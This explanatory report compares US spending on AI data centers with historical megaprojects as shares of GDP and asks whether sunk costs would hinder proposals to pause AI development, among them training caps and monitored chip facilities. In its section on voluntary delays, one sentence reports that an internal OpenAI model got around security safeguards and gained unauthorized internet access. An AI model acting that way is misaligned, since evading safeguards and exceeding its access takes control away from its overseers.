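# AI capital spending compared with historical megaprojects, and whether it locks in AI development

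## What is being built, and what would it mean to pause?

Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI), and the firms that supply their computing power, are building data centers on a scale with few precedents. *Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026) projects that this construction in the United States will take a larger share of the country's economy through 2032 than the railroads or highways did when they were built. Researchers, legislators and some heads of AI companies have called for a pause in parts of AI development. Spending of this size gives owners, lenders, landlords and towns something to lose from a pause, and they may resist one they would not have minded before the building began. How strong their reasons are depends on what the money buys and exactly what a pause would stop.

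### Inside a data center

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the computing power behind AI, defines an AI data center as one or more neighboring buildings that share an owner or operator and run hardware specialized for AI. Most of that hardware is graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that carry out many calculations in parallel. They sit in racks, metal cabinets a little over two meters tall, and a common Nvidia model holds 72 of them. Packing the chips closely lets them exchange data quickly, but it also concentrates heat. A rack of ordinary servers draws about 10 kilowatts. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*, an AI rack draws more than 100, enough for 100 American homes. Fans cannot remove that much heat, so a liquid coolant flows through metal plates on the chips, and large chillers outside the building release the heat into the air. The site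 also needs substations, high-voltage lines, backup diesel generators, and often its own gas turbines.

Developers state the size of a site by the electricity it can draw. Van Nieuwerburgh takes as a typical unit a campus of 200 megawatts (MW), which uses about as much electricity in a year as 170,000 average American households. Cooling and other overheads take a sixth of the power. The rest is enough for some 1,170 racks, or about 84,000 GPUs. The costs divide as follows, with a campus of one gigawatt (GW, or 1,000 MW) taken as five such units:

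| Part of the campus | 200 MW | 1 GW |
|---|---|---|
| Computing equipment | $5.6 billion | $28 billion |
| Building | $2.2 billion | $11 billion |
| Added power infrastructure | $0.4 billion | $2 billion |
| Total | $8.2 billion | $41 billion |

*Data Centers*, a set of slides by Van Nieuwerburgh (March 2026), assigns 70 percent of the equipment cost to GPU servers, 15 percent to the network that links them, and the rest to storage, ordinary processors and racks. On that split, the GPU servers cost about $3.9 billion, nearly half the price of the whole campus. Individual projects vary. Epoch AI puts Stargate Abilene, a campus of roughly 1 GW in Texas for OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, at $32 billion, a few thousand construction workers and about two years of building.

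The expensive parts also age fastest. Van Nieuwerburgh's slides list a useful life of four to six years for GPUs and 30 to 35 years for power equipment. Epoch AI's cost model of a 1 GW data center converts purchase prices into yearly costs. Each dollar spent on servers costs the owner 24 cents a year, and each dollar spent on the building costs 13 cents. The whole center costs about $8.5 billion a year to own and run. An owner who had to switch the machines off would save little of that, because electricity accounts for only about $0.6 billion at the prices and usage the model assumes.

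### Who builds, who rents and who lends

Most of the demand comes from the hyperscalers, the few firms that run computing at the largest scale: Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle. They used to build and own most of their data centers, but now they also lease from developers such as Digital Realty and Equinix or share ownership with investment funds. Van Nieuwerburgh expects their investment in 2026 to exceed the cash from their operations for the first time. AI developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, get much of their computing power through the hyperscalers, whose good credit ratings make lenders willing to finance the buildings. The lenders include banks, bond buyers and private credit funds, which lend outside the banks and the public bond markets. The borrower is often a special-purpose vehicle (SPV), a separate company set up to own one project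 and borrow against it. Some AI developers rely heavily on lenders. When Anthropic announced a $50 billion infrastructure plan in November 2025, its annualized revenue was below $9 billion, and Epoch AI has since traced nearly $50 billion of debt connected with the company's buildout.

### Training and inference

These machines do two kinds of work, training and inference. Training produces a model and is an investment in a future product. The computers process enormous amounts of data and adjust the model's weights, the billions or trillions of numbers that determine its output, until it performs well. Researchers measure the size of a training run in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Inference is the use of a finished model, which is what customers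 pay for. The computers apply the weights to each request and return an answer.

The same chips can do both training and inference, which makes a large difference to what a pause would cost. If a law stopped large training runs, the owner of a training campus could try to rent it out for inference. Van Nieuwerburgh and Epoch AI disagree about how easy that would be. In the March draft of the paper, Van Nieuwerburgh wrote that inference often needs to be near population centers so that answers arrive quickly, whereas training can go wherever power is cheap. The slides therefore list remote locations as an obstacle to conversion. Epoch AI thinks distance hardly matters for language models, because a signal from Texas reaches New York in about 12.5 milliseconds, while a model needs around ten seconds to write a thousand words. Epoch's arithmetic is persuasive for chatbots and similar services,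 and it suggests that a remote campus would be easier to convert than the location argument implies. Even so, the owner might not find enough paying customers for all that capacity.

### Money spent, money owed and lock-in

Capital expenditure, or capex, is money spent on long-lived assets such as buildings, power equipment and chips, as opposed to running costs such as electricity and wages. A sunk cost is money already spent that cannot be recovered. Committed spending is money a firm has not yet paid but owes under signed contracts such as leases and purchase orders. Lock-in occurs when past choices make changing course much harder, economically or politically, than it would have been at the start.

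Suppose a baker spends $60,000 on an oven and on fitting out a rented shop, and signs a five-year lease at $2,000 a month. The $60,000 is capex, and the flour is a running cost. After a year she considers closing. A dealer offers $15,000 for the oven, so the other $45,000 is sunk. The remaining four years of rent, $96,000, are committed, so she owes them even if she closes, unless the landlord finds another tenant. If she had dropped the idea before buying or signing anything, it would have cost her nothing. Now she is partly locked in, and more so if her staff and the landlord press her to stay.

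An AI company is in much the same position with larger sums. The money it spent on chips is only partly sunk as long as someone else would buy them, but a pause that applied to every buyer would lower the resale price just when owners needed to sell. AI companies also owe money on leases. Van Nieuwerburgh's March draft cites a count by the rating agency Moody's of about $970 billion in lease commitments at the hyperscalers, $660 billion of it off their balance sheets.

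### Four things that people call a pause

The most concrete form of pause is a halt to construction. Sanders's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*, a Senate bill from March 2026, would bar anyone from starting or continuing work to build or upgrade an AI data center until Congress has passed laws on product safety, workers' share of the gains, and the effects on electricity bills and the environment. The ban covers any site that develops or runs AI models at scale. It also covers sites above 20 MW that can feed 20 kW to a single rack or that cool their hardware with liquid. Van Nieuwerburgh's standard campus is ten times over the 20 MW limit, and its racks are seven times over the 20 kW limit. Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a House version in June (*Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, 2026).

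Such a law would hurt firms with half-finished buildings, land, equipment on order, or leases that start when the building opens. Owners of finished data centers might benefit, because a shortfall in new capacity could raise the value of existing capacity, as Van Nieuwerburgh points out in his March draft. But if "upgrade" covers replacing old chips with new ones, finished centers would also fall behind within a few years.

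A cap on large training runs would restrict how data centers are used without restricting the buildings themselves. The most detailed proposal is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that regards advanced AI as a threat to human survival. It drafts a treaty, to be led by the United States and China, that would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, about one five-hundredth of the estimate for Grok 4, and require approval for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. Because the same chips are used for training and inference, inspectors would have to see how owners use them, so the treaty would confine any cluster larger than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips (about $500,000 worth in 2025) to monitored facilities. It would also limit research to keep better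 algorithms from getting around the cap. *The Closing Window* (2026) argues that governments should preserve their ability to carry out the same scheme, including its compute threshold, monitored data centers and tracked chip production.

*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), which works from the same draft treaty, allows developers to keep serving their existing models. A cap mainly destroys the expected value of models that do not yet exist, which removes part of the reason for building more capacity. Scher and colleagues acknowledge costs to industry and financial markets and say that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist.

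Two AI companies have already delayed training voluntarily, a much milder step than an indefinite cap. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced on November 30, 2026 that the company had put off pre-training its next model until at least January. (Pre-training is the first and usually the largest stage of training.) Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reported that OpenAI had delayed the training of its most powerful models in September, after an internal model got around security safeguards and gained unauthorized access to the internet. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *人类可能控制不住AI了，两大巨头接连发出警告* (2026), put Anthropic's delay at six weeks or more and added that Amodei had asked Congress for government authority to halt the development of models too powerful to control, and for a wait of 60 to 90 days before a developer may use a finished model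 to train its successor. Anthropic's shares rose about 7 percent that day. The rise is weak evidence of how investors would price an indefinite cap, because other news about the company was circulating and a delay of a few weeks interrupts neither rent nor revenue.

A limit on deployment restricts the release or use of models, but not their creation. The Sanders bill includes such a limit among its conditions for lifting the construction ban, requiring federal officials to review and approve AI products before release. A rule like this applies to new products, so a developer could keep selling its old ones while waiting for approval. An order to withdraw models already in use would be far harsher, because it would cut off the inference income that pays the rent, which in turn pays the lenders. The chips could still be used for training, but nobody would be paying for the resulting models.

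The most far-reaching kind of pause would dismantle existing capacity. Krueger (2026), in *The midterms weren't really about data centers*, argues that a moratorium on new data centers is not enough and proposes what he and 26 co-authors call a "hardwired" pause. Chipmakers would stop producing chips that can train models, and owners would replace the ones they have with chips that can only run approved models. Krueger, a machine learning researcher who also founded a group that campaigns on AI risk, says governments could locate and control more than 99.9 percent of existing chips, and that the plan would not wreck the American economy. On Van Nieuwerburgh's figures, it would still write off the chips, which are the largest expense in every campus, though the buildings and power lines would remain useful. Owners replace GPUs after four to six years anyway, so a gradual exchange would cost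 them much less than an immediate one. The treaty that Scher and colleagues propose would instead move most chips to monitored sites, where they would keep running.

The question is whether money already spent makes any of these four policies harder to adopt, for whom, and by how much. Stopping might destroy so much value, or endanger so many lenders, that a government would hesitate on economic grounds alone. Or the people who stand to lose might have enough influence to block a law even if the economy could bear its total cost. Those with the most influence may not be those who would be hurt most. A hyperscaler that could easily survive a construction halt may have more influence in Congress than a developer that the halt would bankrupt.

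## How large is AI spending next to the railways, the Manhattan Project, Apollo and nuclear power?

In the third quarter of 2026, American spending on data centers and the equipment inside them was running at about 2.5 percent of gross domestic product (GDP). Roughly half of that is growth since the AI boom began, and firms were already spending the other half on computers and networks. The growth alone is about three times the share of GDP that the Manhattan Project or the Apollo program took in its most expensive year. American railroads took around 2.2 to 2.5 percent of GDP on average in the 1870s and 1880s, and far more in their peak years. The claim that AI is a larger undertaking than the railroads rests on a projection to 2032, and most of the projected spending has not happened yet.

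A project's share of GDP is its cost in a year divided by GDP in the same year. For old projects, this is a better measure than inflation-adjusted dollars because the economy of 1944 was much smaller than today's, so the same purchasing power took up a larger share of it. But writers differ on which AI spending to count. Some count all data center spending, others count only the increase, and some include what American firms build abroad. Comparisons can also mislead when they set one project's peak year against another's average over decades.

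### AI spending so far

The most quoted numbers come from company accounts. Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, collected the hyperscalers' capital spending from regulatory filings and earnings announcements. Their 2026 figures date from the spring, and Fortune reported higher spending plans for most of the firms in October 2026 (*Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree*).

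| Capex worldwide, $ billion | 2022 | 2025 | 2026, spring plans | 2026, October plans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 64 | 132 | 200 | about 220 |
| Alphabet | 31 | 91 | 180 | up to 205 |
| Microsoft | 24 | 65 | 175 | about 170 |
| Meta | 31 | 72 | 135 | up to 145 |
| Oracle | 5 | 21 | 65 | – |
| Total | 155 | 381 | 755 | – |

The October plans add up to about $805 billion, using Oracle's spring figure. The firms measure capex differently. Microsoft's figure, for example, includes some leased equipment, and its fiscal year ends in June. These differences are probably one reason the 2025 total is lower than the "more than $400 billion" in Van Nieuwerburgh's September draft. The table also leaves out xAI and four smaller companies that rent out computing power, which together spent about $38 billion in 2025.

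The $805 billion includes spending on things other than AI and spending outside the United States. Amazon's capex, for example, pays for warehouses as well as servers. Epoch AI assumes that about 70 percent of hyperscaler capex is spent in the United States, which would leave about $240 billion spent in other countries. This share is approximate because the companies do not publish a full breakdown by country.

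These two adjustments explain most of the disagreement between published figures. Wachter and Wachter divide the $755 billion by a GDP of $31.5 trillion and get 2.4 percent, while warning that they are dividing worldwide spending by the output of one country. If 70 percent of the spending is American, the share falls to 1.7 percent. If one also subtracts the $155 billion that the same firms were spending in 2022, before the boom, the sum becomes:

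($755 billion − $155 billion) × 0.7 = $420 billion

$420 billion ÷ $31.5 trillion = 1.3 percent

Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, also arrives at 1.3 percent, using a different method. Furman, an economist who chaired President Obama's Council of Economic Advisers, starts from government statistics on investment inside the United States. Computers, communications equipment and data center construction together came to about $840 billion a year, or 2.5 percent of GDP. Furman extends the 2015 to 2022 trend to the present and counts only the investment above it, which was 1.3 percent of GDP in the third quarter of 2026 and on course for 1.6 percent by the end of the year. The exact match with the company accounts is partly luck, because the two methods cover different firms and different months, but their agreement makes a much larger or smaller figure hard to defend.

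Epoch AI also works from official statistics but gets a lower figure. Juniewicz (2026), in *The AI boom has doubled computing infrastructure's share of US GDP*, put AI investment at about 0.8 percent of GDP in the first quarter of 2026, and all computing infrastructure at 1.5 percent, up from an average of 0.7 percent in 2015–2022. Part of the gap with Furman's estimate comes from timing, since spending was rising fast and the two estimates are six months apart. The rest probably comes from network equipment. The official series for communications equipment mixes data center switches with ordinary telephone and office networks, so Epoch replaces it with its own estimate, based on the revenues of Nvidia and Arista, a maker of network switches. Epoch's method for computers is close to Furman's, and both could miss some AI spending, because if a company cut its ordinary computer budget to buy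 AI servers, only the net increase would appear above the trend.

A third approach starts with company spending and adjusts for most of these problems. Goldman Sachs' *Global AI Investment Is Forecast to Exceed $1 Trillion in 2026* (2026) subtracts the hyperscalers' 2022 capex, adds private companies and firms outside the United States, and assigns spending to countries by the reported locations of projects. The result for 2026 is $1 trillion worldwide, of which $581 billion, or 1.8 percent of GDP, is in the United States. The bank's economists checked this against AI suppliers' profits and against trade and investment statistics, and got similar totals. A reasonable range for US spending on AI itself in 2026 is therefore 1.3 to 1.8 percent of GDP, below the 2.5 percent figure, which covers the whole data center and network industry.

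Other published figures measure different things. Fortune (2025) reported an estimate by the investor and blogger Paul Kedrosky that spending on AI data centers was nearing 2 percent of GDP. Kedrosky doubled the actual spending to account for its knock-on effects in the rest of the economy, but the railroad figures in the same comparison aren't adjusted this way. Apricitas' *America's $1T AI Gamble* gets 3.5 percent by including all investment in software, much of which has little to do with AI.

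### The projection to 2032

Van Nieuwerburgh's comparison with the railroads uses money that companies have yet to spend. The March draft took 200 gigawatts of announced and planned American capacity, multiplied it by $41 billion per gigawatt, and spread the result over the eight years from 2025 to 2032. It assumed that GDP in current dollars would grow by 5 percent a year. Starting from about $30.5 trillion, GDP would then average $36.4 trillion over the period:

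200 × $41 billion = $8.2 trillion

$8.2 trillion ÷ 8 years = $1.03 trillion a year

$1.03 trillion ÷ $36.4 trillion = 2.8 percent

In September Van Nieuwerburgh raised the total to $10.3 trillion and the average share to 3.63 percent, although the projected capacity finished by 2032 had fallen to 183 gigawatts. At $41 billion each, those gigawatts would cost $7.5 trillion. The remaining $2.8 trillion comes from adding a 4 percent annual rise in the cost of a megawatt and the money spent before the end of 2032 on another 117 gigawatts that will open later. The model assumes that developers will never complete a further 227 gigawatts, or 43 percent of the pipeline, according to EconoTimes' *AI Infrastructure Scenario Would Top Past U.S. Investment Booms by GDP Share* (2026).

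AI spending's share of GDP is not very sensitive to economic growth. Van Nieuwerburgh discussed this on a Brookings podcast in October, and 许 published a Chinese transcript in *史上最大投资潮！AI基建年均达美国GDP的3.6%，是铁路时代1.6倍、互联网时代的3倍*. If GDP grew 5 percent a year in current dollars, the average share would fall to about 3.5 percent. In an AI-driven boom with real growth of 4 percent, it would fall to about 3 percent. The share depends far more on the assumption that companies will keep building at all.

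By the end of 2026 they will have spent only a small part of the projected $10.3 trillion. If 70 percent of the hyperscalers' 2025 capex was spent in the United States, that is about $270 billion. Adding Goldman Sachs' figure for 2026 gives $850 billion, or 8 percent of the projection. Counting the smaller firms would raise this a little. To reach the projected total, the United States would have to spend close to $1.6 trillion a year from 2027 to 2032, nearly three times the 2026 rate and around 4 percent of GDP. Goldman Sachs expects 2.5 percent of GDP in 2027 and 2.8 percent in 2028, though its strategists think the analysts' forecasts behind the 2027 figure are too low. Wachter and Wachter estimate $1.09 trillion for the five hyperscalers in 2027, but that figure is worldwide, and none of the five had published a budget for that year.

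If AI development were paused in 2027, more than nine-tenths of the projected $10.3 trillion would therefore still be unspent. Some of that money would be committed under contracts, but the full total could not be counted as already sunk.

### Railroads, and where the 6 percent comes from

Estimates of American railroad spending include a figure of 6 percent of GDP and one between 2 and 3 percent. Both can be right, because the first is a peak and the second is an average. Writers who think AI spending is modest often cite the peak, while those who think it is enormous tend to cite the average.

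The 6 percent figure for railroads traces back to *Capital in Transportation, Communications, and Public Utilities* (Ulmer, 1960), a National Bureau of Economic Research study that reconstructed annual investment by American railroads and utilities from 1870. Bloomberg columnist Justin Fox divided Ulmer's railroad figures by modern estimates of GDP in an article that Advisor Perspectives republished in 2025. He found that railroad investment averaged 2.4 percent of GDP over the 1870s and 1880s. It came close to 6 percent near the beginning of that period and fell to 0.3 percent in the depression after 1893. A few months before Fox's article, Kedrosky gave 6 percent as the figure for railroads in the late 1800s without mentioning the average. A widely copied ranking of American megaprojects lists the 6 percent under the year 1870 and cites Ulmer through another source.

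The peak is much less certain than the average. Ulmer had samples of railroad accounts for only about every third year. He filled in the years between with the help of a series on miles of track, which he called a poor guide to spending. Companies often pay for a line well before or after it opens, so this method can put spending in the wrong year. That hardly affects a twenty-year average, but it can badly distort a single year. Economic historians later estimated the stock of track and equipment from physical records and found that it did not rise and fall with Ulmer's dollar figures. The GDP figures for the period are also later estimates, since nobody measured GDP at the time.

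Other estimates of the peak are lower. *I won a Pulitzer for explaining the Great Depression* (Ahamed 2026) puts railroad spending at $400 million a year in the early 1870s, nearly 5 percent of GDP, with an average of roughly 2.5 percent over the two decades. Van Nieuwerburgh said on the podcast that the railroads exceeded 4 percent in some years. That series leaves out locomotives and cars, and including them would raise its peak and average. Taken together, the estimates put the average at 2.2 to 2.5 percent of GDP and the peak between 4 and 6 percent.

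Ahamed also puts AI spending at 2 to 3 percent of GDP, about equal to railroad spending. That range is the $800 billion to $1 trillion a year that the large technology companies and AI developers plan to spend worldwide, as a share of American GDP alone. On the domestic figures above, AI spending in 2026 is somewhat below the railroad average and less than half the railroad peak.

An even higher figure, 20 percent of GDP, comes from a misreading. Kedrosky wrote in 2025 that AI capex had reached about 20 percent of the railroads' peak share of GDP, which is 1.2 percent divided by 6 percent. In online discussions this became a claim that the railroads had once taken 20 percent of GDP. The forum commenter tripletao looked for a source and instead found a College of William & Mary working paper with figures of 2.5 percent for the 1840s, 2.9 percent for the 1850s and 4.3 percent for 1848 to 1854.

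The March draft of Van Nieuwerburgh's paper put railroad spending at 2.4 percent of GDP for 1865 to 1890. The revised figure is 2.24 percent for 1870 to 1890. GDP averaged about $11 billion a year in that period, which implies that the companies spent about $5 billion in total. The choice of years favors AI, because the two railroad decades include the slump after the panic of 1873, while the eight AI years are all boom years, including the projected ones. Using only the railroads' best eight years would narrow the gap and might close it.

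Britain's railway mania lasted only a few years but was more intense than anything in the American record. By historians' estimates, railway companies spent a little over £40 million at its height in 1847, when national income was about £600 million. That is around 7 percent, four times the American AI share in 2026.

### The Manhattan Project and Apollo

The AI buildout is already larger, as a share of the economy, than the Manhattan Project was, though people who call for a "Manhattan Project for AI" usually mean something very large. The standard comparison is a 2009 report by Deborah Stine for the Congressional Research Service, which advises members of Congress. Stine put the cost of the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs between 1942 and 1946, at $22 billion in 2008 dollars, or about $2.2 billion at the time. Apollo, which landed astronauts on the Moon, cost $98 billion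 in 2008 dollars over 14 years. Each cost about 0.4 percent of GDP in its most expensive year.

The widely copied ranking of megaprojects gives higher shares, 0.9 percent for the Manhattan Project in 1945 and 0.7 percent for Apollo in 1966. Its compiler explains that every figure is the spending of a single peak year. For these two projects that is wrong, and one can see what happened by working backwards. The ranking lists the Manhattan Project at $36 billion in 2025 dollars. Consumer prices rose about eighteenfold between 1945 and 2025, so this is $2 billion in the money of the day, approximately the cost of the entire project. The two calculations are:

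Whole project over one year's GDP: $2.0 billion ÷ $228 billion = 0.9 percent

Spending in 1944 over GDP in 1944: $0.94 billion ÷ $224 billion = 0.4 percent

For Apollo the ranking has $59 billion in 2025 dollars. Prices rose about tenfold from 1966, which makes $5.9 billion, and that was the budget of the whole National Aeronautics and Space Administration (NASA), including its satellites, planetary probes and aircraft research. Apollo's own budget that year was just under $3 billion:

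All of NASA: $5.9 billion ÷ $815 billion = 0.7 percent

Apollo: $3.0 billion ÷ $815 billion = 0.4 percent

The Apollo figure could arguably be slightly higher. NASA reported a final cost of $25.4 billion to Congress in 1973, compared with $19.4 billion in the program's own budget lines. The larger sum included launch sites, tracking stations and other support. Spread over 14 years, it is still only 0.2 percent of GDP a year. The Manhattan Project also averaged about 0.2 percent.

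If AI took 1.3 to 1.8 percent in 2026, its share was three to four and a half times the peak share of either project, whereas the ranking implies it was about twice as large. The ranking is also wrong about AI spending, because it assigns $500 billion to 2024, when the five hyperscalers spent $226 billion worldwide on everything.

### Nuclear power

No standard figure exists for what the United States spent on building nuclear plants each year, but a rough calculation is possible. American nuclear capacity rose from about 52 gigawatts in 1980 to 100 in 1990, so utilities brought 48 gigawatts into service in what was also the most expensive decade. Costs differed enormously between plants. Suppose the average was $3,000 per kilowatt in the money of the day, including interest during construction. The plants then cost $144 billion. Suppose also that the utilities spent half of this in the four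 busiest years, around 1982, when GDP was $3.3 trillion:

48 million kilowatts × $3,000 = $144 billion

$72 billion ÷ 4 years = $18 billion a year

$18 billion ÷ $3.3 trillion = 0.5 percent

The share would be 0.4 percent at $2,000 per kilowatt and 0.7 percent at $4,000. Including the money utilities spent on plants they later abandoned would raise it, but probably not to near 1 percent.

France is the country most often cited as having staked its economy on nuclear power. The Cour des comptes, the French national audit office, calculated in 2012 that the 58 reactors then running had cost €83 billion to build, in 2010 prices and without interest. Their combined capacity was 63 gigawatts, so they cost about €1,300 per kilowatt. At that rate, the roughly 41 gigawatts that came into service during the 1980s cost about €54 billion, or €5.4 billion a year. French GDP in the early 1980s was around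 €1.15 trillion in the same prices, so the program took about 0.5 percent of GDP a year through the decade. If spending in the busiest year was a third above that average, the peak was a little over 0.6 percent. Including interest would raise that share somewhat.

Nuclear construction at its height took a similar share of the economy in France and the United States, because France, with an economy about a fifth of the size, added almost as much capacity but paid far less for each reactor. In both countries, that share was smaller than the share AI spending takes in the United States now.

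### The other building booms

Van Nieuwerburgh's estimates for the remaining American booms changed a good deal between March and September. The estimate for electrification in the early twentieth century fell from 1.1 percent of GDP to about 0.5 percent, and the one for highways fell from 1.6 percent to 1.1 percent. The estimate for telecoms and fiber, from 1996 to 2003, rose from 0.8 percent to 1.1 percent. Van Nieuwerburgh acknowledges that the historical estimates do not all use the same basis and warns against false precision, and the size of these revisions supports that warning.

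The highway figure, usually labelled as the Interstate Highway System, must include other roads if it still covers 1956–1973, as it did in March. Over that period, 1.1 percent of GDP comes to about $160 billion. The entire interstate system cost about $129 billion, and its construction continued into the 1990s.

AI spending has clearly overtaken the fiber boom of the late 1990s, but not yet clearly the dot-com boom as a whole, when companies of every kind were also buying computers and software. Wachter and Wachter put the peak of telecom investment at about 1.5 percent of GDP. Fox includes computers and software and finds that investment in information technology peaked at 4.6 percent of GDP at the end of 2000. Ahamed says it rose from 3 percent to nearly 5 percent between 1995 and 2000. That increase of nearly 2 percentage points is slightly more than the 1.6 points above trend that Furman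 expects for AI at the end of 2026.

The table below lists AI spending to date separately from the projection. Where no source gives a total cost, the table shows a figure calculated from the average share.

| Project and years | Cost in money of the day | Average share of GDP, % | Peak-year share, % | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US data centers and equipment, all, third quarter of 2026 | $840 billion a year | – | 2.5 so far | Furman |
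| US AI investment, 2026 | $581 billion | – | 1.8 so far | Goldman Sachs |
| US AI buildout, 2025–2032 (projected) | $10.3 trillion | 3.6 | – | Van Nieuwerburgh |
| US railroads, 1870–1890 | about $5 billion (implied) | 2.2–2.5 | 4–6 | Van Nieuwerburgh; Ahamed; Ulmer, by way of Fox |
| British railways, 1840s | over £40 million in 1847 | – | about 7 | Historians' estimates |
| Electrification, 1905–1925 | about $6 billion (implied) | 0.5 | – | 许 |
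| US highways, 1956–1973 | about $160 billion (implied) | 1.1 | – | 许 |
| US telecoms and fiber, 1996–2003 | about $0.9 trillion (implied) | 1.1 | about 1.5 | EconoTimes; Wachter and Wachter |
| Manhattan Project, 1942–1946 | $2.2 billion | 0.2 | 0.4 | Stine; calculation above |
| Apollo, 1960–1973 | $19–25 billion | 0.2 | 0.4 | Stine; NASA budgets |
| US nuclear plants finished in the 1980s | about $144 billion | 0.4 | 0.5 (0.4–0.7) | Calculation above |
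| French nuclear plants finished in the 1980s | €54 billion (2010 prices) | 0.5 | about 0.6 | Cour des comptes; calculation above |

### What a share of GDP leaves out

Of two projects that take the same share of GDP, one can be much harder to stop than the other, partly because of who pays. Taxpayers funded the Manhattan Project and Apollo, so Congress could shrink either by voting less money. Congress doesn't vote on Amazon's capital spending, so a government that wants less of it has to restrict what private owners do with their property, and the owners can lobby and sue. The railroads are the closer parallel in this respect. Ahamed notes that bonds paid for more than three-quarters of their construction, which spread the risk among investors in America and Europe. American utilities built nuclear plants largely with borrowed money that they expected to recover from customers' bills, and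 France built its reactors through a state-owned utility.

A national percentage also doesn't show how heavily a project weighs on the firms behind it. Five companies account for most AI capital spending. Fox calculates that Oracle's capital spending equaled 46.5 percent of its revenue over the four quarters before October 2025, a higher share than WorldCom, the telecom company that later collapsed, ever reached in the 1990s. Oracle would find a loss of that size harder to absorb than an economy would find a loss of 2 percent of GDP.

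Shares of GDP also don't account for how long the assets last. A railway tunnel may carry trains for a century, but owners replace chips within a few years and must keep spending to maintain the same capacity. A year of AI spending therefore leaves less behind than a year of railroad-age spending at the same share of GDP.

Even when data centers are built in the United States, much of the money goes abroad. A server assembled in Asia and installed in Texas counts as American investment, but also as an import, and GDP does not include imports. Furman assumes that 75 percent of the spending above trend goes on imports, with shares of close to 90 percent for computers, 80 percent for communications equipment and only about 10 percent for construction. Of the 1.3 percent of GDP, about 1 point therefore goes to foreign suppliers and 0.3 points pay for work and goods produced in the United States.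 The Manhattan Project spent most of its 0.4 percent at home. Measured by the work it gives American builders and manufacturers, the AI boom's addition to earlier spending is no larger than the Manhattan Project was at its height. If construction stopped, many of the suppliers most exposed to lost sales would be in Taiwan and South Korea, where people have no vote in American elections.

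## When does money already spent bind a later decision?

Money already spent can keep a project going in three ways. People may refuse to stop because they hate to waste it, which is the sunk cost fallacy. They may have a sound reason to continue, because once the project is built, running it can be worth more than closing it. Or the project may have gained owners, workers and host towns with enough influence to protect it, even if everyone else would be better off without it. Claims that AI investment is "locked in" often fail to distinguish these causes, which have different remedies. Better judgment might correct the fallacy, but it wouldn't change a sound calculation or reduce the influence of the people who benefit from the project.

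### The sunk cost fallacy

In standard economic theory, a decision should depend only on future costs and benefits. A baker who spent $45,000 on her oven and shop should decide whether to close just as she would if she had inherited them.

*The Psychology of Sunk Cost* (Arkes and Blumer, 1985) reported the experiments that made the sunk cost fallacy famous. Arkes and Blumer asked 61 students to imagine that they had paid $100 for a ski trip to Michigan and $50 for one to Wisconsin, and that they expected to enjoy the Wisconsin trip more. The trips turned out to be on the same weekend, and neither could be refunded. More than half (33) chose the Michigan trip. When Arkes and Blumer asked another 181 students the same question, only a third chose Michigan, and students who had taken economics did no better than the rest.

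They also tested the effect with real purchases. The first 60 buyers of season tickets at a university theater were randomly assigned to pay the normal $15 or a discounted price of $13 or $8. Over the first five plays, the full-price group used an average of 4.1 tickets and the discount groups 3.3. Over the last five plays, the groups did not differ significantly. Each group had fewer than 20 people, and the early difference is significant by the usual standard only if one assumes its direction in advance.

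In the experiment closest to an investment decision, Arkes and Blumer asked students about an airline that had put $10 million into building a plane that radar could not detect. When the project was 90 percent complete, a rival began selling a better plane. Of 48 students, 41 would have spent the last 10 percent of the budget to finish. When nothing had yet been spent and the whole plane would cost $1 million, only 10 of 60 would have started, and raising the price to $10 million gave the same result. But Arkes and Blumer did not ask whether students would pay $1 million to finish a plane that someone else had nearly built, so it is unclear how many chose to finish because of the money already spent and how many because they thought $1 million was a bargain for a $10 million plane.

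Barry Staw's *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy* (1976) introduced the idea of escalation of commitment, or putting more into a failing course of action because of what one has already put in. Business students played an executive who gave research money to one of a company's two divisions and later divided another $20 million between them. Students who had chosen the first division themselves and then saw it do badly gave it about $13 million more. Those whose choice had done well, or who had taken over from another executive, gave the division funded earlier $8–10 million. Personal responsibility therefore seemed to matter, and *Vicarious entrapment* cites several later studies in which removing it reduced escalation. But *Individual Differences and the Escalation of Commitment Paradigm* (Singer and Singer, 1986) repeated the part of Staw's experiment in which the first choice failed and found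 no escalation.

Later evidence is just as mixed. Across about a hundred samples, mostly of people making hypothetical choices, the average effect is moderate, at around half a standard deviation. Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Ichiba and Stalinski (2025), in *To the Depths of the Sunk Cost*, found a much smaller effect with real money. They sold 1,806 people a ticket to a paid counting task and set its price at random after the sale. People who paid $2 more worked 1.1 minutes longer, on an average of about 14 minutes, an effect of 0.09 standard deviations. In a second experiment, making YouTube users wait longer before they could skip an advertisement did not make them watch more of the video. They also list field trials with water purifiers, mosquito nets and tutorials that found no effect. Negrini, Riedl and Wibral (2020), in *Sunk cost in investment decisions*, studied a choice closer to a company's,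 whether to put more money into a project already under way, and did not find the standard bias either.

Guenzel's *In Too Deep* provides the best evidence on companies. It studies mergers in which the buyer paid with a fixed number of its own shares. If the stock market rose between signing and completion, the buyer paid more for reasons unrelated to the quality of the business. An increase in the market change from the 25th to the 75th percentile (8.5 percentage points) made buyers 8–9 percent less likely to sell the business later. The effect shrank by 30–50 percent once the chief executive who had made the deal left, and it was weaker in firms short of money. Professional managers therefore seem to let sunk costs influence their decisions. A bias of this size would delay some exits, but it could not keep an industry building against strong reasons to stop.

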